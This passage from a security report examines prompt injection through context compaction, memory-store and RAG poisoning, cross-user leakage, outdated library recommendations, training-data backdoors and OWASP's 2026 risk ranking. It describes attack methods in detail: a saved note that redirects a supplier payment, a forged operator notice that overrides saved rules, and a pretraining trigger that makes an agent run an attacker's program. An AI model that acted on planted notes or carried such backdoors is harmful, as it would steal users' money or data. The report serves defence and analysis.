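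An attacker can also cause the loss on purpose. The summariser reads tool results, so text planted in one can make it leave out a rule. A Claude model that resisted Chen's first version of this attack broke the rules in 65% of cases after he tried several wordings.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen protects rules by storing them separately and adding them back after each compaction, as do Wang and colleagues. Chen's version, constraint pinning, reduced violations to zero in the main tests and added only about 47 tokens. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well in applications that never summarise that message, but users normally can't edit system messages.

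Wang and colleagues use a small model to pick out rules from the user's messages as they arrive, and it found more than 90% of them. They then tested whether a model followed the rules on two-choice questions, where guessing would be right half the time. The model chose the permitted answer in about 54% of cases after ordinary compaction and in 93% to 96% when it had the list of rules. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, a rule in a stranger's email shouldn't get onto the list.

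A saved rule is still text that the model can fail to follow. Chen inserted a notice replacing the saved rules, written to look as if it came from the company running the assistant. The violation rate rose from zero to 17%, and was still 10% after he labelled the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation. For an instruction like Yue's, a developer could instead withhold the delete function from the model until the user clicks a button, which works even if every summary omits the rule.

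### How an application remembers

A summary lasts for one session. To keep information for later sessions, applications save text in a memory store. Either the model produces a tool call that saves a note, as Ingrid's assistant did with her preference for short messages, or a separate model extracts from the transcript facts that seem worth keeping.

When a new session begins, code copies notes from the store into the context window. It can load them all if there are only a few. Otherwise, it represents each note and the new question as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the notes closest to the question. The model reads these notes in the same sequence of text as the rest of its input, so a saved note can influence it as much as the email it came from.

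The following attack on Ingrid's assistant takes two sessions:

| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid's request | Summarise this week's supplier mail | Fill in the payment form for Halden's invoice |
| Text from the attacker in the context window | An email in Halden's name with a new bank account | The saved note |
| The model's output | A correct summary, and a tool call that saves the account as Halden's | A tool call that enters the attacker's account |

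Nothing bad seems to happen on Monday. On Thursday, a detector that scans incoming mail doesn't check the note, because the assistant reads it from its own store. The note contains a false fact and no command, so it doesn't look like an injected instruction. If the application doesn't record where notes come from, this one looks the same as something Ingrid said herself. Deleting Monday's email wouldn't help, because the note would still be in the store.

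ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security company Forcepoint demonstrated the same pattern with a travel assistant. Forcepoint's web page looked like ordinary travel advice but also contained text that human visitors couldn't see. The assistant's browser tool downloaded the whole page, and a separate program extracted all the text, so the model had no way to tell which parts had been hidden. The assistant saved the hidden text as a useful fact and, in a later session, recommended a fake booking service. The demonstration covered one system, so it gives no success rate.

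### Measuring memory poisoning

An attack of this kind has to succeed twice. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) therefore measures the share of attempts in which the agent saves the hostile note (W) and, among those, the share in which the note influences a later session (U). The share that succeeds from beginning to end is:

W × U

If an agent saves the note in 80% of attempts and half of the saved notes have an effect, the attack succeeds in 40% of attempts. A study that reports only the 80% can make the danger look twice as large as it is.

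The first step, getting an assistant to save a chosen note, is often easy. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers using the assistants' normal user interfaces succeeded in 24 of 25 cases with ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, in 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 with Kimi K2.6. With so few cases, 24 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

The second step depends mostly on what the user asks next. The same researchers measured complete attacks on several models whose memory was managed by separate software:

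| What the attacker wanted | Success when the later request was related | Success when it was unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the model's answers | 41.0% to 73.9% | 0.0% to 1.0% |
| An action by an agent | 3.0% to 66.0% | 0.0% to 5.0% |

Much of this happens because a search selects which notes the model sees. In the tests of agent actions, the search returned the hostile note for 94% to 98% of related requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. A note with a false bank account for Halden is therefore dangerous when Ingrid pays Halden, but mostly harmless when she asks about her holiday. An attacker has a large advantage if he knows which tasks his victim repeats.

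Other experiments differ in how much access they give the attacker. In MemGhost, described earlier, the attacker only had to send an email. In MINJA, an older attack, the attacker only has to ask an agent ordinary-looking questions, which the agent saves along with its answers. MINJA's inventors claimed to plant a record in more than 95% of attempts and achieve the intended effect in more than 70% on most of their datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that those tests mostly used idealised conditions, so real products may be harder to attack. MINJA harms other users only if the agent saves everyone's questions in the same store.

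*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. Hostile notes in their memory steered their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases, although all ten completed more than 91% of tasks correctly when their memory was clean. Notes that arrived through tool results or messages from other agents did more damage than notes from the user. Letting an agent save things while it is reading mail or web pages is therefore especially risky.

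The software that manages the memory also has a large effect. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared five memory systems, and all of them were vulnerable. One of them, Mem0, saved the hostile text in only 61% of attempts, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts and loses some of the wording. The systems differed even more in how often they later retrieved what they had saved. A company therefore can't use a rate measured on one product to estimate the rate for another, even if both use the same model.

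### Poisoned document collections

A document collection used for RAG can carry hostile text from one session to the next, as a memory store can. For the attack to work, the search must return the attacker's document for the targeted question, and the document's wording must then lead the model to the answer or action the attacker wants.

A large collection offers little protection. Suppose Ingrid's company has 100,000 documents, and the search copies the five most relevant into the context window. If only three documents deal with deliveries from Halden, and the attacker adds a fourth on exactly that subject, it will probably be among the five copied when someone asks about those deliveries. He can also write a document to match many questions, as Aim's researchers did with the long email they used for EchoLeak.

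An attacker doesn't necessarily need an account at the company. The company's application may automatically import support tickets, supplier catalogues or public web pages, any of which can contain text from outsiders. Natanzi and Tang distinguish between attackers who control a page that an application might fetch and attackers who can influence the training data. The first kind has an easier job, because their text can take effect as soon as the application has indexed it. But the company can also undo the damage more easily, by deleting the document.

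A false paragraph planted in the receiving procedure affects everyone whose question retrieves it, whereas a hostile note in Ingrid's own memory store affects only her. The paragraph may not contain any instruction to the model. If it gives the wrong phone number for reporting a missing delivery, a model that repeats the number is doing what Ingrid asked.

Outdated documents cause the same kind of error without an attacker. If last year's price list is still in the collection, the search may return it ahead of the current one. Natanzi and Tang recommend checking how recent documents are, keeping lists of approved sources, and labeling each document with where it came from.

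### Leakage between users

Ingrid's saved notes might contain the prices she has negotiated with Halden. If the application stores everyone's notes together and searches them only by meaning, a colleague who asks what Halden charges could receive Ingrid's notes. In a product that serves several companies, a competitor could receive them. This can happen without any fault in the model, which answers from the text it receives in its context window. Natanzi and Tang make the same point about document searches, which can reveal files that a user has no right to see even when the model itself is safe.

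When users share a memory store, one user can plant a note that another user's session retrieves. Natanzi and Tang call this cross-user memory contamination. The attacker may be an ordinary customer who never contacts the victim.

The usual defence is to attach an owner to each note and have code filter by owner before it searches. The owner's identity must come from the login, not from an argument that the model supplies. If the application instead takes the five best matches from all users and then removes other users' notes, it may be left with none of the user's own. An attacker could cause this by saving many notes similar to the user's.

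Caches can leak a little information between users too, even though they don't store text. A request that matches a cached prompt costs less and usually returns faster. Someone who can see the difference could submit guesses at what another user has sent and learn when one matches. OpenAI lets developers give each customer a separate cache key, which helps prevent this.

### Does memory do more harm than good?

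A stateless application has one security advantage. A user can get rid of an injection by starting a new chat, unless the injection has already changed something outside the model. If the application has a memory store, an injection saved as a note can influence every session that loads it. If the note has a 5% chance of affecting each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it affects at least one of 20 is 64%.

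A model that keeps nothing between calls is only partly protected from an attacker's email, because the email stays in the mailbox after the session ends. The next search can return it and expose the model to the same attack again. For an assistant that reads outside documents, those documents act as a kind of memory, even if its developer never added one.

Leaving out memory can also make the assistant less safe. Suppose Ingrid once told the assistant never to change a supplier's bank details without a phone call. Without a memory store, she has to repeat this rule every session, and one day she will forget. A saved rule protects her each time the application loads it. This is a reason to keep memory but restrict what may enter it. In Ingrid's case, most of the benefit comes from preferences and rules she typed herself, while most of the risk comes from facts in strangers' emails.

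### Protecting the write and read steps

A defence at the write step keeps bad notes out of the store, and one at the read step limits what a saved note can do.

**Recorded origin** helps at both. When the model produces a tool call that saves a note, code can't tell which sentence the note came from, but it can check what was in the context window. If that included an outsider's email, the code has to label the note as untrusted, even if the note only records that Ingrid likes short messages. Many harmless notes will get the label, which is a nuisance. An application can reduce the problem by saving preferences only from Ingrid's own messages, in a separate model call that contains nothing else. Wang and colleagues collect rules in a similar way.

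Chen's forged notice still worked in 10% of cases when the rules carried a label, which suggests that showing the label to the model is less reliable than having code act on it. Code could leave untrusted notes out of any session in which the assistant can make payments, or refuse to enter an account number that appears only in such a note. Recording each note's origin also helps after an attack, because an administrator can find and delete every note from the same sender.

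**User confirmation** works against attacks that rely on the user not noticing, as MemGhost does. If code showed Ingrid each new note with its source and waited for her approval, she would see that an email had supplied a new bank account for Halden. None of the studies here measured how carefully people read such requests. Someone who sees 20 a day will probably start to approve them without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about notes that involve money, contacts, permissions or security rules.

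**Filters** look for suspicious notes before the application saves them. Forcepoint recommends giving each note a risk score and rejecting, quarantining or marking the worst, or asking the user about them, but the ITPro article gives no figures for how well this works. The MINJA paper reports that moderation models and memory sanitisation failed against its attack because each planted record looked like a reasonable piece of work. A filter has the same difficulty with the note about Halden's new bank account, which would be normal if it were true.

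**Expiry** limits how long a hostile note can last. Forcepoint warns that a planted fact can come up months later, which a 30-day limit would prevent. If the model saves the same fact again, the new note must keep the old date. Otherwise, a false account number that Ingrid pays every month would never expire. The rules Ingrid sets herself should last longer, so the limit only works well with a record of where each note came from.

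**Separation by user** is the most dependable of these measures because code can enforce it completely. It stops a stranger's notes from reaching Ingrid through a shared store, but it doesn't help when the stranger writes to her directly and her assistant saves what he says. Halden's bank details are safest in the company's supplier database, where only the accounts department can change them and the payment function can look them up without going through the model.

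## What is exposed when knowledge is fixed at training?

A model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again, so a company can't correct a fact in them the way its accounts department can correct a supplier's bank details in a database within a minute. The model lacks information about events after its training cutoff and keeps whatever it learned before, including private text, outdated advice and anything an attacker managed to plant.

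### When does a model's knowledge end?

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge ends earlier on some subjects than on others. *Dated Data* (2024) tested models on dated versions of the same documents to find which version each model predicted best. The date of that version, called the effective cutoff, often differed drastically from the published one. One cause is that new editions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, also contain older text. Another is that near-copies of an old page can remain after developers try to remove duplicates from their training data, and can outnumber the current version.

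Training data also covers recent events less thoroughly, because people keep writing about an event for years. A software release from two months before the cutoff will normally appear on far fewer pages than one from two years before it.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) looked for models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The prompt told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score suddenly changed.

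| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Scores dropped in | Declined to answer after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
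| Gemma 3 (4B) | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

A model's statement about its own cutoff is a prediction like any other output, and gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years earlier than the one OpenAI reports. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drops in accuracy may mark separate stages of training. But accuracy dropped in the second half of February 2023 for at least eleven models from nine companies, which suggests a common cause, such as harder questions from then on or a shared source of training text.

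The models also differ in how often they decline to answer. After September 2023, gpt-oss-120b still answered about two thirds of the questions, but its average score was 0.19 out of 2, so most of its answers were wrong.

A model may not recognize that its knowledge is old because its training text doesn't change when the world does. A page from 2023 that calls a program "the latest version" still has the same influence on the weights in 2026. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood, it relied on older, less protective American limits without expressing doubt or mentioning that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. An application can put today's date into the context window, which lets the model infer that time has passed but not which facts have changed.

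### A flaw disclosed after the cutoff

Suppose a developer at Ingrid's company asks GPT-5.4, running without a search tool, to write a program that reads Halden's price lists. The flaw and the request in the timeline are invented. The other dates come from a study, described below, of the library versions that models recommend.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Half of the library versions that GPT-5.4 names are older than this |
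| August 2025 | GPT-5.4's training cutoff |
| November 2025 | A researcher discloses that a hostile spreadsheet can take over any computer that opens it with a certain library, and the maintainers publish a repaired version |
| March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 |
| June 2026 | The developer asks for the program, and the model names the library's version from April 2024 |

The program works, so the developer has no reason to suspect anything. GPT-5.4 couldn't have learned about the flaw, and its knowledge was already seven months out of date at release. But the cutoff isn't the only cause. If the researcher had disclosed the flaw in January 2025, the training data could have contained the warning, but the model might still have named the version from April 2024.

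A security team faces the same gap if it asks an assistant without a search tool whether its software has known flaws. An answer of "none known" can mean only that the model produced none from its training. The model might decline to answer a question about a specific new flaw, but some models in the news test seldom declined, and they may be no more careful about security notices. A conventional vulnerability scanner avoids the problem by comparing the installed versions with a database that its supplier keeps up to date.

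The cutoff matters less when the assistant examines the program's code for mistakes. A missing password check can look the same in 2026 as it did in 2020, so the assistant can recognise it even if nobody has reported that particular case.

### Why models recommend old versions

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python tasks from the programming site Stack Overflow. In one test, each model had to write a version number next to every library it used. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the programs used at least one library version with a flaw listed in CVE, a public catalogue of known security flaws. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had flaws rated high or critical. The researchers chose only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so these rates would be lower for Python programs in general.

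Even at the model's training cutoff, the median version was already 9 to 31 months old, depending on the model. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they rely on cutoffs taken from the models' own answers. Qwen3.5's answer was January 2026, only a month before its release. For GPT-5.4, whose developer publishes a cutoff, the gap was about 16 months.

Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the model's cutoff, so missing information can't explain most of this exposure. Wang and colleagues think that popular old versions appear so often in documentation and project files that they outweigh recent releases. A notice to stop using a version may appear only a few times. The same imbalance could lead a model to suggest an encryption method that experts have replaced but that still appears in years of tutorials, although the study tested only library versions.

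Different models also tend to choose the same version of a library. When they named a version of requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the time it was 2.31.0, which has a known flaw. An attacker who can exploit a flaw in a commonly chosen version could reach many otherwise unrelated programs whose developers used a model.

The overall rates include some flaws in versions that the models didn't specify. When a model named no version, the researchers assumed that the developer would install the newest one available in February 2026. The vulnerable version they counted most often, with 400 cases across all ten models, was 6.0.1 of the web framework Django. It came out in January 2026, after the cutoffs of nearly all the models, so most of those cases must come from this assumption.

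When GPT-5.4 wrote a separate list of required libraries, it named a version only 6% of the time, so nearly all its libraries counted as the newest release. Even then, 28% of its programs had a known flaw. When it wrote versions next to the libraries, it named one 95% of the time, and 46% of its programs had a known flaw. Old versions therefore seem to add roughly 18 percentage points to an already considerable risk, though the programs in the two tests didn't use exactly the same libraries.

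Old library versions can also stop a program from running. Python 3.12 no longer includes distutils, a module that many older libraries need during installation. In a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic compatibility check under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under 3.12. To check whether the versions were the cause, Wang and colleagues left the code unchanged and tried library releases just before or after the one the model had named. This fixed between 17% and 55% of the installation failures they examined.

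About 11% of the version numbers didn't exist for the package the model named. Models often wrote version 4.8.0 of OpenCV, an image-processing library, although its real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. An invented version is less dangerous than an invented package name, because an outsider can't publish a new version of someone else's package. The lack of recent projects in training data is riskier for repository addresses, because it led models to invent owner names that an attacker could register.

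### Text that a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage when its weights make that exact passage very probable. Researchers commonly test for this with 100 tokens from the training data. As *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes, they give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the 50 token probabilities:

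0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605    0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model reproduces the passage in about 60% of attempts. At 90% per token, it does so in only 0.5% of attempts, but someone who tries 300 times still has a 79% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models, starting from each book's opening words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word. In most other cases, the output followed part of the first chapter and then diverged. The researchers usually ran the procedure only once per book, so more attempts might have recovered more. They don't claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorises more than the other three models.

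Natanzi and Tang name both duplicated and rare sequences among the texts that attackers can most easily extract. Famous books could therefore be at risk because the web holds many copies of them, but so could a customer list or password that someone published by accident, even if few pages contain it.

Exact output doesn't prove that a model memorised a text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compared passages from the training data with similar passages that the models had never seen. In one comparison, capable models reproduced both kinds at about the same rate, because they were copying text already in the prompt. The paper therefore counts a passage as extracted only if the model assigns it a higher probability than it would assign to unseen passages of the same kind.

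When a company investigates why an employee's assistant printed a colleague's salary, the number may have come from the model's weights, a document in the context window or a note in the memory store. The saved context window is the easiest place to start looking. Natanzi and Tang point out that each source needs its own protection. Removing memorised text from the weights helps if the model learned the salary in training, but the document search also has to respect access rights.

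### Can anyone delete text from the weights?

Because the weights have no separate entry for each fact, a company can't set access rights for one person's data within them or delete it on request. The developer could retrain the model from scratch without a former employee's file, but few companies would do that for one person. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer changes the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the file.

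It is hard to show that unlearning has worked. Suppose it reduces the chance that a model reproduces a home address from 60% to 0.5% per query. A tester who asks ten times will probably never see the address, but an attacker who asks 300 times probably will. The model may also reveal the address in response to a different question, such as who lives on a certain street. Testers would also have to check whether unlearning damaged knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

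*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 studies, lists verifiable forgetting among directions for future research. A company that must honour deletion requests is therefore safer if it never trains on personal files and instead fetches them through a search that respects access rights.

Some developers might instead filter the address out of the model's output. The address would still be in the weights, and the filter would have to store it in some form. Storing a hash would avoid keeping the address in readable text, but a small change in spelling would then get past the filter.

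### Poisoned training data

An attacker can exploit the fact that a model's knowledge is fixed at training by planting documents that the developer will train on. The aim is usually to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

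The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their data. If the attack's success had depended on that percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

The result also held for other behaviours. When the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack required.

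These experiments skip several steps between a planted web page and a harmful product. The models trained from scratch learned only to write gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't let an attacker steal anything. Commercial models may have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

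In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined those later stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was an unusual string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary folder name containing a particular company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

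Later training didn't remove the backdoor. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the folder name made the largest model produce the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. The average rate for a single try could be anywhere from about 8% to 93%, based on that figure alone. The unusual string worked for only 10.5% of requests. Larger models were more vulnerable, and the rate for the folder name was only 13.1% in the smallest. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored as well on normal tasks as unpoisoned models.

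A share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents in this experiment, so we can't assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with the unusual string as the trigger. The attack worked for 1.4% of requests, again with 32 tries each, but in a single training run. A run with 20 times as much poisoned data gave 0.8%, so rates this low mostly show that some effect remained.

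An attacker would still have to get that many documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Developers filter their data, but the most effective documents in the later study read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter has little to detect them by. Unlike with a RAG collection, deleting a poisoned document from the training data doesn't undo the damage, because the backdoor is already in the model's weights.

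### Which remedies work?

No single remedy solves both the problem of missing knowledge and the problem of text that a model can't forget.

| Remedy | Supplies recent facts | Removes learned text | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training again from the beginning | Up to a new cutoff | Yes, if the developer leaves the text out | Cost, and the wait for the next model |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | Some | Not reliably | May damage older knowledge |
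| Editing the weights | A few chosen facts | Not reliably | Someone must know which facts are wrong |
| Search or lookup during the request | Yes | No | Depends on the source |

Training a new model moves the cutoff but doesn't necessarily bring the advice up to date. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 about seven months after the two Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues tested. But the median library version that Qwen3.5 recommended still dated from June 2023, only one to three months later than the Qwen3 models' medians.

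Fine-tuning costs less, but Pęzik and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned before. They give this as one reason developers rarely make major updates to an existing model. Fine-tuning data can also be poisoned, as the experiment with Llama 3.1 showed.

Editing is meant to change the weights behind a single fact, such as which version of a library has a certain flaw. It might suit one important error, but the ten models recommended 1,289 different vulnerable versions, and people keep discovering new flaws, so a developer would never finish editing.

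Supplying current facts with the request works much better. Wang and colleagues compared four prompts. The first gave no help, and the second told the model to avoid versions with known flaws. The third listed, for each library, the newest version without a known flaw, or the version with the fewest if every version had one. The fourth also included the 20 most relevant function descriptions from the documentation of those versions. The table shows the share of programs with at least one known flaw.

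| Model | No help | Told to avoid flaws | List of safer versions | List and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The warning did not help, even though most of the flaws were public before the training cutoff. The list cut exposure by about half to three quarters in these models. Some flaws remained because roughly 9% of the libraries had no clean version and the models added libraries that weren't on the list.

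The list also made far more programs compatible with their libraries, raising the share from 32% to 88% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding documentation changed the result by less than three percentage points for any model. The researchers searched the documentation with the words of the question, which describe what the program should do but often don't mention the functions it will need. A better search might help more.

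The researchers compiled the list from a vulnerability database and the package registry, which are narrower and more dependable than the open web. A general web search can answer many more questions, but it also brings untrusted content into the context window, including any instructions an attacker has put on a page. The model may also fail to search when it should. Pęzik and colleagues note that a question can depend on recent events even when its wording doesn't show it, as with the question about lead.

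The developer at Ingrid's company doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement about library versions. Code can look up every library in the finished program, including those the model added on its own, and reject versions with known flaws. When no database covers a question, the model has to combine the pages it finds with what it learned in training, and the two may disagree. Wang and colleagues suspect that documentation sometimes made the programs slightly worse because the model had one version described in its context window and had learned another in training.

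## How much harm have these weaknesses caused in practice?

Most of the attack success rates so far come from researchers who attacked systems they had set up themselves. Such rates show what an attacker could do, but not how many people have lost money or data. A count of real harm has to keep four kinds of evidence apart:

- In a demonstration, researchers make an attack work in their own test, for instance by emailing a mailbox they control.
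- A disclosed vulnerability is a published flaw in a real product, whether or not criminals have used it.
- An attempt is an attack on a real target, such as a hostile email that reaches Ingrid's inbox, whatever her assistant does with it.
- A confirmed loss needs evidence of damage, such as Halden's price agreement turning up on an outsider's server.

EchoLeak was a demonstration and then a disclosed vulnerability, but it has no known victims.

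### The OWASP ranking

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in LLM applications. Security practitioners chose the risks in earlier editions by vote. For the 2026 edition, published in early August, the project also used records of actual incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that his team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The team then built classifiers, programs that processed each record, which found 6,639 incidents with enough detail to categorize and left out the other 1,075 (14%).

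The vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The data can still change a risk's position. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's positions in the two rankings, a risk that came ninth in the vote and second in the incident data would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, about two places higher than in the vote alone.

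Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the final order with the previous ranks:

| 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Someone's text makes the model act against the developer or user | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, rights or freedom than its task needs | 6 |
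| 4 | Supply chain | An outside component is compromised | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with training | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up costs or overload the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a decision or action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The system prompt or other hidden text leaks | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search behind RAG has a flaw | 8 |
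| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. The widest gap was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the data. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in both. Unbounded consumption rose four places, mainly because practitioners now worry more about cost.

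Averaging positions can't explain why injection came first. Injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so it would score at least 3.5. Disclosure, if it came second in both, would score 2 and lead the list. OWASP must have combined something other than positions, such as the size of each risk's vote, or adjusted for injection's low count. According to Invicti, injection kept its place mainly because the project's leaders believe that good defences keep the count low.

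### Why misinformation ranks so high in the data

Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, while harm databases list events that hurt someone or could have. OWASP's 6,639 incidents therefore mix disclosed vulnerabilities with losses and aren't a count of victims.

A harm database is likely to contain many cases of false answers, because they can occur without an attacker and the person who relied on one can often see afterwards what went wrong. OWASP's category is also wide enough to include most of a model's mistakes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent.

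OWASP argues that wrong output has become more dangerous because it now triggers tool calls as well as chat replies. Invicti gives an invented example in which an assistant reports a nonexistent flaw and wastes three hours of an engineer's time. Curl's maintainers really did spend hours on false vulnerability reports. The incident data is good evidence that this kind of trouble is common, but weaker evidence of how serious it is, because a wasted afternoon and a stolen customer database each count as one incident.

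### Why prompt injection hardly appears

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", says its report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. This is consistent with attacks on some recent models succeeding less often than before. But incident databases don't record blocked attempts, so the count would look the same if nobody had attacked. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better models can't explain the low count, but controls outside the model still could, because an injection does little damage when the hijacked assistant has no useful function to call.

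Some attacks probably go undetected because the resulting tool calls look like ones the user is allowed to make. A company's own network monitoring could also have missed ShadowLeak.

A company that does discover such an attack may have no duty to report it. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security) lists the legal deadlines for reporting incidents. DORA, the European Union's rules for the financial sector, allows four hours for major incidents, and NIS2, which covers essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incidents with frontier models, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days. A purchasing department whose assistant leaked a price list would often fall outside all four laws. Another European reporting deadline took effect on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security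 problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

Companies keep quiet about other failures too, so under-reporting explains why prompt injection ranks low only if injection goes unreported more often than they do. That is plausible, because it is so hard to trace a failure back to injection.

A record may also name the damage and not the attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges its ten risks in three rings:

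- The outer ring holds the ways in: injection, supply chain and poisoning.
- The middle ring holds weaknesses that carry an attack further, including excessive agency and improper output handling.
- The centre holds the damage: disclosure, excessive consumption and misinformation.

EchoLeak fits all three categories because an email gave the model instructions, faulty code let a link through, and private data could leave. A classifier that gives each record only one category could file such a case under any of the three. The victim of a real attack would probably report a data leak, because it would discover what it had lost before it found out how the attack worked.

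This would move cases from injection to disclosure and excessive agency, two categories where the data supported a high rank. To find out how many, someone would have to reread a sample of those records and trace each one to its cause. Classifier errors could also change the counts. If 2,000 records concerned misinformation and the classifiers wrongly moved 5% of them to one small category, that category would gain 100 false cases.

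It is also possible that few criminals have tried. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no known victims. Only about 1% of the invented package names that Churilov accidentally published had been registered, and attackers may not have been behind those registrations. This may be changing. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing indirect injection tools for use against agents, but this doesn't show how often anyone has used them.

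Counting attempts would help decide between these explanations. A mail provider or a web search company could scan for text written to instruct an AI assistant, whether or not it had any effect. Many attempts and few losses would suggest either that defences work or that victims don't notice. Few attempts would suggest that attackers aren't yet interested. The scan would also pick up jokes, researchers' tests and job applicants' hidden sentences, so its total would overstate the number of criminal attempts. It could also miss the best attacks, such as the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned an AI system.

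The count for injection is almost certainly too low because incidents are hard to trace and classify, though nobody can say by how much. The low count is therefore poor evidence either that injection does little harm or that the defences work.

### Security advisories for agents

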